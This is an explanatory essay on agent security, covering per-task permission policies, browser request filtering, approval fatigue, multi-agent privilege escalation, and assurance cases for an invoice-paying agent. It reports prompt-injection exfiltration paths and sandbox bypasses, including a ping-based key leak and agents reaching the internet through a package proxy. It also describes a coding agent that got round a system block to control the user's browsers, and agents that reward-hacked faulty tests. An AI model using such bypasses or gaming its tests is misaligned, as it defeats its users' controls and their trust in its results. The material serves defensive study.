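Much software has no programming interface that an agent could use. Websites might solve this by publishing typed tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) thought this unlikely to happen soon, since most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Adoption may be faster this time, because shops that want orders from their customers' agents have a commercial reason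 to publish tools sooner. But Zhou and colleagues found that even where software has ready-made commands, they are often incomplete.

Rare tasks are a second source of cost. Suppose the office wants to add a function to Design B for credit notes. The number it would have to process each year to break even is:

(cost of building ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ saving per credit note

If the function costs £3,000 to build, lasts three years and needs £500 of upkeep a year, it costs £1,500 a year. The office would need to issue 250 credit notes a year to break even if the function saved £6 on each, or 25 if it saved £60. These figures are invented. Coding agents have probably made such functions cheaper to write, but somebody still has to test code that moves money. A general agent can attempt its first credit note without anyone building or testing a function.

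Maintenance work grows with the number of agents, because each has its own functions, permissions and tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar burden for sandboxing, which it calls safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

People also want agents that can work from incomplete instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and summarises both. Few users would object, but the agent has changed its task because of something it read. Prompt injection works the same way, so a design that prevents it tends to prevent this useful behaviour too.

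*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists OpenClaw and 30 similar open-source projects, and describes such agents as useful but insecure by default. The list is some evidence of demand because it shows that developers are interested, though it doesn't show how many people use the projects.

The best evidence that users work around restrictions comes from Claude Code, which used to ask for approval before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically. Many of these rules, such as one that approves anything run through Python, allow almost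 as much as having no check at all. Programmers can change such settings more easily than most office workers, but a clerk whose agent keeps refusing can go back to doing the job by hand, with full access.

### Writing a policy for one request

A fixed policy has to suit every task the agent might perform. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, instead propose writing a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

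1. A separate model receives the user's request, the documentation for the tools, and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name and a list of email addresses. It doesn't read any emails or files.
2. This model writes a policy that states which tools the agent may use, with what arguments, and why. The developer can require the user to approve it.
3. The agent starts work and reads whatever it needs, including untrusted content.
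4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the call with the policy. If the policy forbids the call, the code blocks it and sends the agent the reason, so that it can try something else.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also forbids deleting email.

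Unlike CaMeL's planner, this agent reads email directly, so an attacker's email could still hijack it. But the agent can also adapt to what it reads, within the policy. Alice's policy doesn't restrict the body of an email, so a hijacked agent could send her private files to any colleague under an "urgent" subject line.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 email and file tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model.

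| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five runs | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The third row supports the complaint that fixed restrictions can make a general agent useless, since every task involved changing something. The security evidence is thinner because the researchers planted only one email, which told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent complied even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to do whatever its urgent emails requested. No policy written in advance could be both strict and useful for that request, because the permissions the request needs depend on emails that the policy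 writer can't read.

### Changing the policy during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this problem by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A model can propose a new policy P′ at any time, but it takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one forbade. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks this by looking for such a call. If it finds one, a person or a rule set up beforehand must approve the change.

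Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model that updates the policy proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. This needs approval because it widens the policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which narrows the policy and takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives both the agent and the model, the agent can't forward the inbox unless someone approves the new permission.

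*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a system that restricts data as well as tools. A permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter passes on only the details that the task needs, and the system discards the temporary agent afterwards. A malicious hotel website can't extract a social security number from an agent that never received it, and any instructions the site plants disappear with that agent.

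Both groups tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and Shi and colleagues also used the ASB benchmark. Attack success here means the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieved their goal. The AgentSandbox figures are averages across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| System and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same as undefended |
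| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same as undefended |
| AgentSandbox, AgentDojo | 44.4% | 4.3% | 82.0%, compared with 83.8% undefended |

These systems reduced task completion much less than CaMeL or Fides did on the same benchmark. However, Progent's results barely test its formal guarantee, because the researchers automatically approved every proposed widening in these tests to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore never stopped anything, and the low attack rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The initial policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, attack success fell to zero, though a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more alert than a busy clerk. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

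Limiting a tool's arguments also seems to work better than removing whole tools. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools for a task and hides the rest. With this defence, 8.9% of attacks succeeded, about twice as many as with AgentSandbox, and the agent completed only 71.2% of harmless tasks. If a task requires a payment tool, an attacker can still use it unless something limits whom it can pay.

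If the office gave a general agent typed tools for its email, accounts and bank, a request to pay today's invoices could produce a policy much like Design B. A later request to ask a supplier for a missing order number would produce a policy that permitted one recipient and no payments. Neither policy could specify the right amount for an invoice that nobody had read, so the office would still need its £1,000 limit. Progent allows permanent rules of this kind, which take priority over anything the model writes for a task.

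### Limiting which sites a browser agent can use

The agent in that example has typed tools, which Design A lacks. For agents that click through websites, Google has built limits into the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design for the Gemini agent that sorts websites into a read-only set and a read-writable set for each task. The agent may read sites in both sets, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set. The browser can withhold everything else from the model, including adverts embedded in a permitted page.

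For example, an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a supermarket needs access to only those two sites. With access limited to them, it can't open the user's email even if a comment on the recipe site hijacks it. A gating function must approve any additional site, and it judges whether the site is relevant without seeing any untrusted web content. A further check limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker.

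Once the sets are fixed, ordinary browser code can enforce them, but choosing them still takes judgement. Google uses a variant of its alignment critic, a model that sees only a description of each proposed action, to vet new sites. Google began with a simpler design that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker reports no error rate for the gating function.

Limiting access by site is too coarse for the invoice office, because its agent needs to act on both the mail site and the bank's site, the two sites where a hijacked agent can do the most harm. Chrome also requires the agent to ask the user before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The agent tries to pause for the user before a payment, and when it does, the security of the payment depends on the user.

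### Filtering web requests

Meng and colleagues wanted finer control than a list of sites provides, but they found that blocking particular actions was easy to get around. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to a forbidden site, it searched for the site and clicked on the result. Their system, CeLLMate, therefore ignores clicks and checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, the layer that COBRA also uses. For example, on GitLab, a site for storing code, the button that adds an access key to an account could be anywhere on the screen, but pressing it always sends the same type of request to the same address.

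CeLLMate relies on a website's developers, or a third party, to publish an "agent sitemap" that labels types of request to the site with meanings such as "place order". They also write a set of possible policies, such as allowing an order only below a certain price. When the user gives the agent a task, a model selects the fewest policies that the task needs and fills in details such as a $50 limit. The model is given only the user's instruction and the policy descriptions, and the user confirms its choice. A browser extension then checks every request to the site against those policies.

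A spending limit is awkward to enforce on Amazon because the order request doesn't include the total price. The extension has to read the total from the checkout page and store it until the order goes through. A $50 limit on each order would still permit two orders of $49, so CeLLMate can also cap the number of requests.

To test CeLLMate's enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, such as stealing access tokens and deleting projects, under a policy that allowed only reading and writing issues. CeLLMate blocked all 12. This is more convincing than a test with injected text, because the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists the injection. However, the test covers only actions outside the policy, and an agent that is allowed to post comments can still post a secret in one.

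Choosing the policy is less reliable. Three leading models chose the right policy for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. In one failure, the user wanted a sofa under $300 added to a wish list, but the model gave the agent permission to add one to the shopping basket instead.

CeLLMate also requires some of the work that general agents are supposed to avoid. The researchers wrote sitemap entries for 51 GitLab operations by hand, which they compare to documenting a programming interface. They are therefore asking websites for considerable effort, though they don't expect those same websites to offer typed tools soon. A third party could write the sitemap instead, but somebody has to update it when the site changes, and CeLLMate provides no protection where the sitemap is incomplete or wrong.

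### Why desktop programs are harder

Desktop programs have no shared layer where a policy could be enforced based on what an action means. To change anything in an online account, a browser has to send the website a message, usually in a standard format. A click in a desktop program instead runs code inside that program, which each developer writes differently. The operating system can detect only low-level effects, such as a change to a file. If the office's accounts program stores its suppliers in a local database, correcting a phone number and replacing a bank account number may both appear as writes to the same file.

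Desktop programs that communicate with a server aren't necessarily easier to check, because many use their own message formats. CeLLMate has this problem even in the browser. It doesn't check WebSockets, live connections that often carry data in a format specific to one application.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't yet handle graphical interfaces, and suggest that a future version could restrict clicks to one region of the screen. That might keep an agent inside one program's window, but it wouldn't distinguish between two buttons that appear in the same place at different times. Gong and colleagues trace each button to the code behind it, which would distinguish them but requires a separate analysis of every program. An office whose bank and accounts software both run in a browser is therefore much better able to limit Design A than one that uses desktop software.

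### Who decides what a task needs

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that access control of this kind is ready for general agents. A phone app usually has one purpose, so its developer can say which permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare them with the code. A general agent has no fixed program to analyse and no developer who knows the task, only a sentence or two from a user who may know nothing about security. They add that some agents, especially those that operate computers, browsers and phones, are "not amenable to such system designs". But they also present CeLLMate, which shares an author (Fernandes) with their paper, as a way to find a meaningful layer for browser agents, so this objection applies most strongly to desktop programs.

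Follow-up requests are another difficulty. After an agent has commented on a bug report, the user may ask it to summarise the same report. Its permissions should change, but it has already read untrusted text. Clearing its memory would be safe but would lose useful information. Keeping its memory means widening or replacing its permissions while that memory may still contain an attacker's instructions.

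A model can also write the wrong policy. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without prior knowledge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make errors in policies too, and that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to loosen its policy. Progent's approval rule prevents that loosening only if whoever approves the changes is willing to refuse them.

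Even a correct policy may allow harm that comes from a combination of actions if each action is checked separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe an agent that is allowed to send an email and uses that permission to flood someone's inbox.

Design B has an advantage here because its policy applies to thousands of invoices. The office has many chances to notice an error in the policy and can afford to have an expert check it. A policy for a single request may run only once, minutes after a model wrote it. For daily tasks, it makes more sense to write the policy once and keep it, which in effect creates a narrow agent. Task-specific permissions are most useful for jobs too rare to justify one.

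### Approval prompts and fatigue

Nearly all these systems prompt a person to approve something, and people are bad at it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage, but the decline within sessions is what one would expect from fatigue.

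Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a model that classifies each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It suits people who want a general agent without constant interruptions, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than on permissions fixed in advance. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that it is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also doubts that any version could stop an attack in which the instructions for testing some software include a routine-looking download that steals data.

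Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. The benefit of automatic review is clearer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where it reduced the share of successful attempts from 19.03% to 5.83%.

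People seem to pay more attention when they are asked about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but they show that users at least read the plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, built a system that automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. The invoice office could do the same by letting code approve ordinary payments to listed suppliers and asking the clerk only about new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large amounts.

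## How a set of narrow agents can regain broad access

An office that wants to automate more than invoice payments can add narrow agents instead of giving its existing agent more access. Suppose it uses three agents. One reads supplier email, one updates supplier records, and one pays invoices as Design B does. Each has far less access than Design A, but a stranger's email can still lead to a payment into the stranger's account.

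A reviewer who examines narrow agents one at a time is likely to miss the broad access they have together. Such a review covers each agent's stated scope, which is the tools and permissions in its configuration. The agent's effective scope is everything it can reach through any chain of permitted steps, including steps that other agents and programs take in response to its output.

### From a supplier's email to a payment

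| Agent | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Email reader | Supplier email | A queue of requests |
| Record keeper | The queue | Supplier records, including bank details |
| Payer | Invoices, purchase orders and supplier records | Payments to listed suppliers, up to £1,000 each |

To find the effective scope, the office can draw a permission graph. Each agent, tool and store of data is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can affect what the second contains or does. Outsiders can potentially affect anything they can reach by following the arrows from something they can write to. In this office, one path is:

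supplier email → email reader → request queue → record keeper → supplier records → payer → bank

A fraudster emails the office, claiming that a genuine supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The email reader files a request, the record keeper updates the account, and the payer sends the next payment there. The email needs no hidden instruction, because each agent is doing its ordinary job. Design B took account numbers only from the office's own list, but that list now contains the fraudster's number. The limit on each payment still applies, but the supplier's money goes to the wrong account until somebody notices.

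*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of chain "semantic privilege escalation". Every tool call is authorised, but the combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to allow. Data theft can work the same way. If three agents each have one part of the lethal trifecta and can exchange messages, together they have all of it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs. One records who holds authority and who delegated it, and the other records where content comes from and where it can go. The office's first graph looks harmless because the office gave each agent its powers directly and no agent passed any on. Only the second graph shows the route from the email to the bank.

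A computer can search such a graph for paths quickly. Listing all the arrows is much harder, because agents can also affect each other through shared folders, logs and saved memories, which people don't usually think of as messages. The graph also tends to make the danger look greater than it is, because a yes-or-no answer and a page of free text each count as one arrow, although the free text gives an attacker far more influence.

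### A coding agent that opened browsers

A single agent can also have a far wider scope in practice than its stated one. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in a web application and a one-line request to look for the cause. He had not given it browser tools. When he returned to his computer, the agent was opening windows in his own Firefox, and later in Safari.

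It did all this through the shell. It wrote a test page and opened it with an ordinary command. The Mac blocked its first attempt to identify the browser window, so the agent wrote a Python program that listed the open windows and then captured the right one with the Mac's screenshot command. To open the dialog box that contained the scrollbar, it edited the application's templates to simulate a keypress. It also wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. The session produced a two-line fix. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, which read the transcript and continued with the same methods.

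The work was useful and impressed Willison, but he concluded that a coding agent can do anything its user can do by typing commands. This makes it hard to judge how narrow an agent is from a list of its tools. His agent had a text interface, a folder of code and one small task, but its shell gave it access to nearly everything on the user's account. An agent with an unrestricted shell is narrow only if a sandbox limits what it can reach.

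*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between agents' settings and their effective scope. It listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, and worked out which ones three coding agents could bring about in 13 configurations. OpenCode's Plan mode stops its main agent from using the normal file-editing tool but leaves it the shell, and the same 537 outcomes were possible as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

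They also found a way around the command checks in OpenAI's Codex. The agent could start a permitted shell and then send it a deletion command, which Codex did not check again. The deletion went through without a reviewer inside the project folder, but the sandbox still blocked it elsewhere. Checking requests is therefore weaker protection than limiting what a program can reach.

### The confused deputy

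In the invoice example, the record keeper uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in a system folder so that it could save usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

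The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and Hardy found that each new rule either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. The proposed solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output to it.

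The problem arises between agents when one treats another's output as a legitimate order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In a chain of agents, the prompt may come from a model that has read an email from a stranger.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain in which one agent researches a task, a second reviews it and a third carries it out, with a supervisor directing them. They replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals, and the last agent carried out every unsafe action. When ordinary code first compared each action with a written policy, none of the unsafe actions went through, even though the reviewer was still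 compromised. Signed approvals alone did not help against an attacker who had the signing key, because a signature is evidence of who approved an action, not of whether the policy allows it.

In another test, the researchers put a forged approval in a document. The reviewer approved no unsafe tasks, but it treated the forgery as suspicious and blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. When the researchers added a model to remove such claims before the review, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The reviewer then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped all of them.

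*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the capability idea to agents by letting each one pass on no more than the permissions it has received. Under such a rule, the record keeper would handle an emailed request with only the authority that came with it, and an email from a supplier carries no authority to change bank details. This would stop the fraudster, but a genuine supplier would also have to wait for someone in the office to authorise the change.

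### Plug-ins with their host's permissions

Plug-ins can widen an agent's access without changing its stated job. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 406 attack tasks run on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a security-focused variant, using five models on each. OpenClaw and NemoClaw load plug-ins into their own central process, so each plug-in gets all of that process's permissions, even if it needs only a few.

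Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on these two platforms, whichever model was in use, because their code runs directly without passing through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it does not load plug-ins bundled with skills. SeClaw's users therefore also go without any features those plug-ins would have added.

On the permission graph, a plug-in of this kind inherits every arrow that leaves its host. If the office added a currency converter to its payer this way, the converter could use the bank credentials. Running the converter as a separate program that receives one amount and returns another would avoid this, but someone would have to build and maintain the connection.

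### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also affect each other's behaviour without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

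Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled as accepted or rejected. The share that cheated was 94% among agents who saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

The teams produced those records themselves, so part of the gap may come from problems that led many agents to cheat regardless of the record. In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's high starting rate has a likely explanation from another experiment, in which a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests had a similar effect.

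Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

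These results are a serious problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time. Suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating. The expected number of cheats is about one, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.93^16 ≈ 69%

If a checker accepts that one cheat and 94% of the other agents copy it, the team produces about 15 cheats. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. Vaid therefore recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. The office could test its payer by showing it a log in which another agent paid an invoice without a purchase order and nobody objected. It is unknown whether the payer would copy this, because Vaid used only programming tasks and gave every agent in a team the same job.

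The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing mathematical proofs. One discovered on its own that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

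### Typed messages

One response is to restrict what agents can send each other. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the agent that reads untrusted text can send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the agent that acts, much like the restricted answers in Fides. In the paper's shopping agent, a quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is.

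The acting agent loses everything else in the review, and someone has to design a suitable format for each job. Designing one for a bug-fixing agent took considerable work. Researchers replaced the written bug report with categories, file numbers and line numbers, then added a planner and a judge to help work out a fix.

This defence does not catch false values, so the fraudster's account number would still pass. The office could leave account numbers out of the format and let the email reader report only which supplier has asked to change its bank details. Strict formats can also lead an agent to leak data through a required field. Niu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro left credentials out of free-text notifications on OpenClaw but included them on SeClaw, where a structured tool had a required field to fill.

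### Labels that follow data between agents

*SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels like those in CaMeL with each message between agents and keeps them until the data meets an explicit rule for release. In the office example, the new account number would still have an "untrusted" label when it reached the payer, and a policy could block the payment.

The drawback is label creep, in which the policy blocks more and more harmless work as the labels spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for different arrangements of agents. Sending messages through a central coordinator spread labels further than sending them directly, because the coordinator picked up the label of everything it forwarded. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread but created more links to monitor. If every agent can contact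 every other, n agents have n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented label creep entirely. Someone therefore has to decide when to remove a label, and a wrong decision reopens the path. The simulation used no language models, so the losses in a real office could be larger or smaller.

### Separation of duties

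Banks and accounts departments have long required two people for sensitive actions, such as one to request a payment and another to approve it. Adding an agent does not automatically create this separation. Chen and colleagues found that the extra agents Codex can create have the same permissions as the main one, so each can do alone whatever the main agent can. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, turning on a model reviewer made its approval necessary for nearly every outcome. However, their measure does not account for how carefully the reviewer checks.

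Models can be poor reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models checked programs that other models had written. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. Several reviewers may also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same forged email, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

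The invoice office can use a telephone call as an independent source. The record keeper could propose a change of bank details, and a clerk could call the supplier on a number from earlier paperwork before approving it. If 20 suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the checks take five hours, far less than reviewing every payment. A supplier may have to wait for its money until the clerk reaches someone. The office also has to make sure the record keeper has no other way to edit the records, such as a shell.

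## What it takes to assure each kind of agent

Suppose the office has built its paying agent, added the telephone check for changed bank details, and tried both on a few dozen invoices. Its auditor, insurer or bank may still ask why anyone should believe the arrangement is safe. Engineers in safety-critical industries answer that question with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

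### Claims, evidence and arguments

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as "the agent never pays a company that is not on the supplier list". The evidence might be the source code of the payment service and a record of failed attempts to pay an unlisted company. The argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim. In this example, it is that every payment goes through the payment service, which refuses any payee not on the list. Without the argument, an auditor couldn't tell whether the tests covered the only route to the bank or one of several.

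*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific purpose and operating context". Like a kitchen knife, a language model can't be shown to be safe for every purpose, however much evidence there is.

Automated driving is a useful model. Developers of driverless cars specify the conditions in which a car is designed to drive, called its operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, these might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, without snow. Testers then know which conditions to sample, and the car can monitor whether it is still within that domain and pull over if it isn't.

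Design B's operating domain could be PDF invoices in pounds, up to ten pages long, from listed suppliers, with an order number and a total of no more than £1,000. Ordinary code can check most of those conditions, and the system can hand an invoice outside the domain to a clerk, much as a self-driving car would pull over. The office could write down the same domain for Design A, the desktop agent, but the agent could still do everything else the clerk's accounts allow. It would also have to recognise for itself when a task had taken it outside the domain.

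The comparison with driving doesn't hold when someone is trying to cause a failure. Unlike a road hazard such as snow, a fraudster can study an invoice agent and write an invoice that meets every condition.

### The argument for narrow agents

The case for narrow agents as a route to assurance has four premises:

1. Someone can list everything the agent is able to do.
2. Software outside the model enforces the limits on those actions.
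3. Testers can assemble inputs that represent real use.
4. Enough useful work fits inside the limits.

If an agent's possible actions are known and its limits hold, the damage it can do is capped. Representative tests then show how often it goes wrong within those limits. But if the limits leave little useful work for the agent to do, nobody in the office will use it, however well assured it is.

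### Listing the possible actions

An assurance case for a desktop agent has to list the agent's possible actions by their effects. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 places to click, and a tester could list them all without learning whether clicking any of them would send money to a criminal.

Design B also has many possible effects. With 200 suppliers and amounts in pence up to £1,000, it can make 20 million different payments. But one sentence describes them all: the agent can pay a listed supplier up to £1,000. An auditor can check that sentence against the code without testing individual payments.

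*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. The same is true of Design B. It might misread a total because of a coffee stain, an unusual font or a column of figures in another currency, and no list of causes would be complete. But it's still possible to list the effects of a misreading, because the payment can't exceed £1,000 whatever the cause.

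The premise therefore holds for Design B as long as the list includes the effects of any agents that act on its output and the side effects of the surrounding software, which the inventory of Microsoft 365 Copilot's tools would have missed. For Design A, the accurate list is "anything the clerk can do", which is of almost no use to an auditor.

### Enforcing the limits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. One attack got around an existing limit in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. Claude Code could still run ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Ping looks up a computer's name before contacting it. An injected instruction could make the agent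 put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would then deliver the key to the attacker's server.

The researchers also discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had blocked the agents from connecting directly to the internet, but they could use a shared service that supplied software packages and could make outside requests on their behalf.

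In both cases, the restriction covered the obvious route and missed another. This error is easier to avoid with a narrow agent because it needs fewer routes. Its developers can remove the rest instead of deciding which uses of them are harmless. They still have to examine any service the agent shares with other programs.

Enforcement is also possible for some general agents, so the premise is not exclusive to narrow ones. In Design A, for example, the bank login lets the agent prepare payments but not release them. But a general agent has many more powers to restrict, and some have no readily available system like the bank's to enforce the limit.

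### Fitting useful work inside the limits

The office can test this premise before it buys a model by counting how many of last year's invoices met the conditions of the operating domain. If 10,200 out of 12,000 did, Design B could handle at most 85% of the work. A company whose invoices mostly involve disputes, part deliveries and foreign currencies might find that only a third qualify, in which case it should probably not build the agent.

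The limits also have to stay as they were when the office made its assurance case. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other government agencies, warns of "scope creep", in which agents end up with more access than they need. In one of its scenarios, the owner of a procurement agent gave it wide access to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only when it was first deployed. If the office raised Design B's payment limit to avoid handovers, the assurance case would no longer match the agent.

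This premise is in tension with the other three. Adding credit notes to the domain would save the clerk time, but it would also add an action to the list, a rule to enforce and a new set of documents to test. The argument works best for high-volume jobs with little variety.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

Suppose the office wants evidence, at 95% confidence, that Design B processes fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices wrongly. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995). If it plans a test that allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 runs. If it plans to allow two, it needs about 6,300.

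An agent has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 1 in 2,000 invoices has half the allowed failure rate, but it would get through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time.

The value of this evidence depends on the cost of a failure. At 12,000 invoices a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 12 failures a year. With Design B, each wrong payment can cost no more than £1,000, so the expected loss is at most £12,000 a year. If a failure by Design A could cost £50,000, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 to keep the expected loss that low. Showing this would take about 150,000 runs without a failure, 50 times as many as Design B needs with its payment limit.

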